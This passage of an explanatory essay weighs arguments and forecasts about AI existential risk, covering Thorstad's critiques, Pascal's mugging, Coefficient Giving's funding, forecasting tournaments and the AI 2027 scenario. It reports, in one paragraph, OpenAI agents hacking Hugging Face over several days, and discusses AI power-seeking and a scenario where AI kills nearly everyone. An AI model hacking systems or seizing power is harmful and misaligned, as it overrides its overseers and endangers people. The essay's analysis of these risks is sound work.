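The best reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a period now, surviving it would lead to a very long and safe future, so a high risk today would not imply a high risk later.

Thorstad shows how much this reply has to assume. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of v, when the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils:

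| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has very high expected value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

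Several writers have tried to explain why the risk would fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far less than the argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose as they grow richer. They therefore spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who expect a catastrophe mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the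 right amount on safety, but people who worry about extinction usually complain that societies spend far too little.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to people who fund AI safety, that a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity from later dangers. He says it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. A donor who relies on this argument has to forecast both that AI may soon kill everyone and, on even thinner evidence, that AI will keep people safe for a very long time if it does not.

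But the donor does not need to be confident in the second forecast. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century. If the danger does end, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains about 200,000v, which adds 2,000v to the expected gain. If the danger never ends, the cut gains only 0.1v. Thorstad's objection therefore does not defeat the astronomical conclusion for anyone who gives lasting safety even a small chance, provided that it makes sense to act on small chances of enormous gains.

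### Pascal's mugging and effects that fade

Bostrom himself published a well-known argument against always acting on tiny chances of huge rewards. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue based on a case by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magical powers to give him something far more valuable. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, so the mugger raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal follows expected value, and the probability he assigns does not shrink as fast as the promised reward grows, he must hand over the wallet.

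Philosophers call the willingness to pay for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit "fanaticism". Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed the simplest way to avoid it, which is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. But any threshold gives odd results. The chance that a seat belt will save someone's life on a short drive is well below one in a million, yet wearing one is still sensible. A defender of the threshold can answer that drivers should consider a lifetime of journeys together, but donors can likewise consider all spending on preventing extinction instead of a single grant.

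Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a deeper difficulty with trading probability for larger prizes. If you always accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a vastly larger prize, each trade looks reasonable, but after enough of them you will have swapped a certain benefit for almost no chance of an enormous one. To avoid this, you must refuse at least one trade, which means letting a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize. Fanaticism, which accepts every trade, and its rejection are both hard to accept, so Pascal's mugging does not prove that expected value is the wrong guide.

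The comparison with the mugger also fits some estimates much better than others. A probability of one in 100,000 is not tiny by everyday standards, and people routinely pay to avoid smaller risks of death. The break-even figure when future people count, one in 40 billion, is much more like the mugger's offer. The quality of the evidence also matters. Data on road deaths give a good idea of how much seat belts reduce risk, but a donor who claims that a grant will reduce extinction risk by one in 40 billion has no similar record.

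In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney examined longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. He asked how long the effects of an action last. In his model, an action may put the world in a better state, such as one where civilisation survives, but each year an unrelated event may cancel the difference. A later disaster may destroy what the action saved, or the world may reach the better state without it.

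The difference lasts for 100 years on average if the chance of such an event is 1% a year, and for a million years if the chance is one in a million a year. Tarsney also modelled a future in which humanity spreads through space, so that the value at stake keeps growing while the difference lasts. He found that the case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. On some plausible assumptions, though, nearly all the expected value comes from those probabilities. A longtermist must then either defend more favourable assumptions about the future or accept fanaticism.

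Longtermists can make a case for preventing extinction relatively easily, because extinction is permanent unless intelligent life appears again. Someone who hopes to benefit the distant future by reforming a law or an institution has to explain why later generations would not undo the reform.

### Whether possible people count

The difference between $12,500 and one cent comes entirely from people who may never exist. In 1984, Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for counting them. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse. The second war would kill only slightly more people, so most of the difference must come from the future it would prevent.

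Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should make people happy but have no similar reason to create happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but nobody is worse off for never having been born. Parfit showed a problem with such views. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that will poison the land in 200 years. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live on that land would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, and someone who counts only harms to particular people cannot condemn it.

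Counting every possible life equally creates its own problem. If each additional life worth living makes the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". Philosophers have not found a theory that avoids all such results, so donors have to decide how to spend their money without a settled answer.

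Bostrom considered what someone who shares Narveson's outlook should do. If nobody now alive will benefit from settling the universe, he thought, extinction belongs "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, and the best use of money depends on detailed comparisons. If advanced technology might greatly extend the lives of people already here, someone with this outlook also has a reason to want it soon. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if new technology would have saved all of them, a year's delay would be worthwhile on this view if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. A cut of one point would justify waiting about 16 months, whereas Bostrom put the figure at 10 million years for those who count possible people.

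A donor who counts only people alive today can still put AI risk first. If Ord is right that AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that catastrophe would mean extinction, then $1 billion has to reduce the risk by only one part in 3,300 to save as many living people as it would if spent on bed nets. This argument gets stronger as the estimated risk rises. It requires a high estimate of the risk and a reason to think that money can reduce it, but no assumption about the next billion years.

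Thorstad (2026) also disputes the high estimate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that to support it, one must show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money is too, yet most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

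That answer is weak evidence, because a system that answers correctly in conversation may act differently when it works on its own. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, though this was far from taking permanent control of the world.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, which dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, has had to decide what to fund while these questions remain open. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It practises "worldview diversification", putting substantial resources behind each of several outlooks it finds plausible. One of these, as Open Philanthropy once defined it, is that a grant should be judged by whether it improves civilisation's long-term prospects. Others put more weight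 on people alive today or on farm animals.

In a 2016 post, Open Philanthropy admitted there was a case for putting all its money behind its best guess. A charity does not go bankrupt if a grant achieves nothing, so it has less reason than an investor to diversify. The main argument for spreading the money was diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy suggested that spending ten times as much on a cause such as AI risk might achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the money does one unit of good under nine of them and five units under the best one. Spreading the money achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving the best worldview all of it only doubles that worldview's five units to 10.

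With these numbers, spreading the money is better only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. If we count only living people, the imaginary programme and the nets differ in expected value by a factor of about three, so it makes sense to fund both. If we count 10¹⁶ future people, they differ by a factor of 400,000, and diminishing returns of this size don't justify buying any nets. Open Philanthropy recognised that its argument applied only to worldviews of roughly similar expected value. It thought they were similar, largely because it distrusted the calculations that made one look overwhelmingly better.

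Open Philanthropy also offered an argument from fairness. People with different values who do not yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with a fortune should give some of it to the others' causes. If ten times the money achieves only twice the good, the rich person would give up at most half of the good a fortune could do for a favourite cause, while the others would gain a great deal. The agreement does not depend on how many future people there might be, so it gives a donor a reason to keep buying bed nets even if the astronomical argument is sound.

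Dividing the money into separate budgets creates another problem, which *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) describes as inconsistent relative values. Suppose an extra $1 million would save 200 lives in either of two years, but would buy one unit of risk reduction in the first year and three in the second. If a funder moved $1 million from risk to health in the first year and the same amount from health to risk in the second, it would save the same number of lives and gain two units of risk reduction, but fixed budgets rule out this exchange. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation tries to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them, and that it still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews.

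Its spending on both sides has grown very fast:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion committed |

The figures for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. The main reason it gives for the increase in AI spending is that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years. In March, Berger had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

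In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced what it called a one-off surge, up from $175 million. The main reason is that the organisation expects donors to have much more to give in the coming years, so it wants to fund good programmes now and help charities grow in time to use the new money. It admits that the money may never arrive, because much of it depends on the value of volatile assets. A secondary reason is the forecast about AI. If AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. The forecast was therefore part of the funder's case for spending more on people who are ill today.

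Coefficient Giving's whole budget was growing in 2026, so neither cause had to shrink. We therefore can't tell which one it would cut if money became scarce, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the current division is right. In July it said that a health grant must save a year of healthy life for every $100 or do as much good in some other way, which is half as demanding as its previous standard. The September announcement gives no comparable standard for AI grants and no estimate of how much the $1 billion will reduce risk.

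## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and what forecasters can know

Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the danger from AI was a personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, sought better estimates by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters, argued about them for months and revised their answers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on either number.

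### How to reward a forecast nobody can check

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or extinction risk in general. Its 80 superforecasters had mostly made their names on political and economic questions that events settled within two years. They worked in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
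2. Experts compared forecasts in teams of experts, and superforecasters in teams of superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's reasons, and everyone could revise a last time.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander explains that the tournament defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. Different definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between Ord's figure and the tournament's.

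Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for accurate answers to questions that would resolve sooner, for reasons that persuaded other people, and for good predictions of what other participants would say. In this last method, called reciprocal scoring, a participant predicts the median estimate of a group of skilled forecasters and earns more for a closer prediction. If those forecasters are trying to be accurate and the participant has no other clue to their answers, the participant's best strategy is to estimate the truth as well.

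In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict each other's forecasts and others to predict the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. But those forecasters had evidence that could lead them to the same answer. Where there is little evidence, people may find it easier to guess which number the others have already seen. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%.

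### Why so few people changed their minds

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 varied widely within each group:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | close to zero |

The experts' upper figure is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower one. The two groups agreed much more closely on questions with plenty of past data, such as how much the planet would warm.

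The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though there was money to be earned by persuading others. This is odd, because people who share their evidence and respect each other's judgement should treat disagreement as a reason to revise their views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. People strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

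The format may also have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the danger seriously, complained that participants had to spread their attention over 59 questions and said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so the experts who took part were probably more worried about it than experts in general.

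The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, at about 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was about how soon AI would become dangerous.

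The wording of the question can make an even larger difference. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, describes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, but even a factor a thousandth as large would change their estimates 750-fold.

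### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of skill. They think none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

A reference class is a set of similar past events used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate changes only modestly if the insurer picks a slightly different group. People have compared the rise of AI to humans driving other species extinct, to the industrial revolution, and to accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these comparisons whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of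 it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer they become as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show what a machine with that much power would do.

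Data alone may not be enough either. Titotal took a statistical pattern that researchers had found in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone, which gave a chance of three in a billion over 50 years. If the pattern curved very slightly downwards, the chance could be 1,000 times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government restricting what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "experts feel that the risk is about 3%" is a poor one. A good explanation matters most when the restriction imposes high costs on particular groups, such as companies that rely on freely downloadable models.

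### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasters who can't explain their numbers can still ask to be trusted on their record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. F reports these probabilities, and G does too, except that G never gives a probability below 1%.

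Two common rules for scoring forecasts are the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and the log score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very long time for the scores to show it:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in 100.
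2. Even there, G is wrong by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 on the log score and 0.01³ ÷ 3 = 0.00000033 on the Brier score.
3. Luck matters much more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N).
4. This falls to the size of F's advantage when N equals 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. That is about 10⁸ forecasts with the log score and 10¹² with the Brier score.

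Someone who always rates a one-in-a-million danger at 1% could still have an excellent record, because no one will ever score a hundred million of one person's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect such a bias.

That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions give F a 95% chance of scoring better than G. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because roughly five of those events will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

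Researchers could run a test like that, but it would measure skill at judging events like dam failures and volcanic eruptions, and someone good at that may still be bad at judging AI. The argument about skill therefore depends on the argument about reference classes, which is the stronger of the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who finds one in a million and 10% equally plausible does best by reporting the average, about 5%. But the average is also the right number for calculating expected value, so reporting it is a mistake only if the forecaster gives the 10% too much weight.

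### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and earlier for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman mainly argues that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently.

Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. Hickman doesn't mention that these numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The contradiction supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found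 it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also gives an example of useful numerical forecasts of an event with few precedents. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its users put the chance at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and about 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and magazines were still publishing articles saying Russia probably would not. The invasion began on 24 February. But in that case troop movements gave forecasters fresh evidence every week, and the answer came within months.

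Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, compares risk estimates to inflation forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he notes that economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s, and argues that debates on existential risk need a similar set of numbers to refer to. This is a good reason to collect the estimates but a weaker reason to trust them, because they can't be checked against events every year as inflation forecasts are.

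Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They answered that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who must argue first, but it is not evidence that the risk is low or that restrictions would raise it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them less priority. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or low.

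Another reader pointed out that it's unclear what the estimates assume about prevention. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 0.38% might think that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but people will take precautions. An official needs to know which, because in the second case cutting the safety budget would make the forecast too low.

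### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of AI models and in a mathematics contest for school pupils:

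| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts,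 but still no better than the formula that extended current trends.

More recent forecasts about shorter periods have done better in some respects. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 in a public survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one exception among the benchmarks. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

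AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasts predicted. Benjamin Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94% by September.

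The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and progress in mathematics surprised them too. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The panel answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the period would have given about a 5% chance of a solution by then.

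The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

It can also be hard to say whether a forecast came true. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence as performance in graduate exams. The panel had a similar problem in June 2026, when its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds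 by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### What the 2026 review recommends

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. But they called the field immature, because few of its forecasts have resolved, which makes track records hard to check, and its benchmarks quickly become outdated. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent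 of the companies whose futures they predict. Their own review falls somewhat short of this, because models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting under human researchers' direction.

A survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss shows how much forecasts depend on definitions. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the time businesses would need to adopt the technology. But respondents were asked to consider only whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the gap is better evidence that respondents had no consistent picture in mind than that they expected slow adoption.

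Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack that is plausible and would do great damage, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how different policies would change the chances of catastrophe.

### *AI 2027* and how its dates have held up

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander helped write it. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research by 50% in early 2026. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any human, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and another in which the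 company slows down and keeps control.

The authors extrapolated trends in computing power and AI skills, ran role-playing exercises and collected comments from about 100 people. They then wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next. They used computer simulations to estimate when a superhuman AI programmer would arrive. One method used the "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had been doubling every few months. In many simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

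Titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then all the doublings together never take more than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, even if AI can complete only a tiny fraction of a second's work at the start. In those runs, the assumption largely determines the date, and the data on current AI skills hardly matter. The AI 2027 team accepted some of titotal's points and revised the model.

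Other critics thought the story's detail would make readers believe it too easily, although each added event makes the whole sequence less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because people will be cautious with it in risky work. The title, "AI 2027", was also misleading about the authors' views, since Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 by the time they published.

At the end of 2025, the authors' new model put the full automation of programming several years later than their old one had. In April 2026, after seeing how well the newest programming agents worked, they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

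The AI 2027 scenario's predictions have a mixed record so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but the best models then scored about 75%. Most of the less measurable predictions, such as that agents would impress people but often be unreliable, were more accurate.

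The scenario's early agents in 2026 are bad at long tasks, even simple ones, whereas by late that year real agents could often complete a day's programming. On the other hand, the scenario has the Chinese government pool its companies' AI research in mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are still separate developers. The most important prediction for that year was the 50% increase in research speed, and the evidence on it is contradictory. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

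### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who expected rapid AI progress have been right more often than sceptics since 2022, and many of them also expect a catastrophe. The tournament allowed a direct test of whether short-term accuracy is a reason to trust the more worried forecasters about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate participants were on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought any long-term disaster was. The questions covered bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI, and with only 38 of them, the analysis could have missed a weak link. But the most and least worried participants had mostly agreed about the near future, so their short-term accuracy is not much evidence about which of them is right about 2100.

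Forecasters who were wrong about the pace of progress should still revise their estimates of the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction if AGI existed by 2070. Their median estimate was 1%, up from their original 0.38%. Even when they assumed AGI would exist, superforecasters were less worried than the median expert, probably because they doubted that it would turn against people or succeed in killing them all.

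The panel's newest estimates follow the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

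In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. An expert who went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 fivefold. That change is much smaller than the disagreement in the tournament, where estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more, so most of the disagreement must come from what people expect powerful AI to do.

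Getting a single figure from the table also requires the chance of rapid progress, for which the panel's 2025 results gave 23%. But the question asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, the 23% is therefore not simply the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is 51% sure that a third of the panel will choose "rapid" has no obvious way to give that as one number. The institute agreed to describe the results more carefully.

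Smaller disasters may provide evidence sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such events happen, investigators will be able to establish whether the AI pursued a goal of its own, made an ordinary error or followed a criminal's instructions. Only the first would be direct evidence for the kind of loss-of-control catastrophe that people fear, but the panel thought that cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

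## The 2023 statement on extinction and the dispute over distraction

The best-known warning that AI could cause human extinction is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, and signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It gives no probability or date. Critics replied that such warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing. Political scientists call this the distraction hypothesis, and because it is a claim about cause and effect, they have been able to test part of it.

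### Two warnings in ten weeks

The dispute began in March 2023 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed. The letter covered both near and distant dangers, asking whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, or one day replace us. Its proposed remedies included audits, legal liability for harm and watermarks to identify machine-made content.

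The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared this concern. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

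The statement makes a modest claim about priorities. It places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above them, and it does not mention discrimination or job loss. The Center for AI Safety added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing. Someone could sign the statement and still want more money for auditing hiring software.

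### Four objections that often come together

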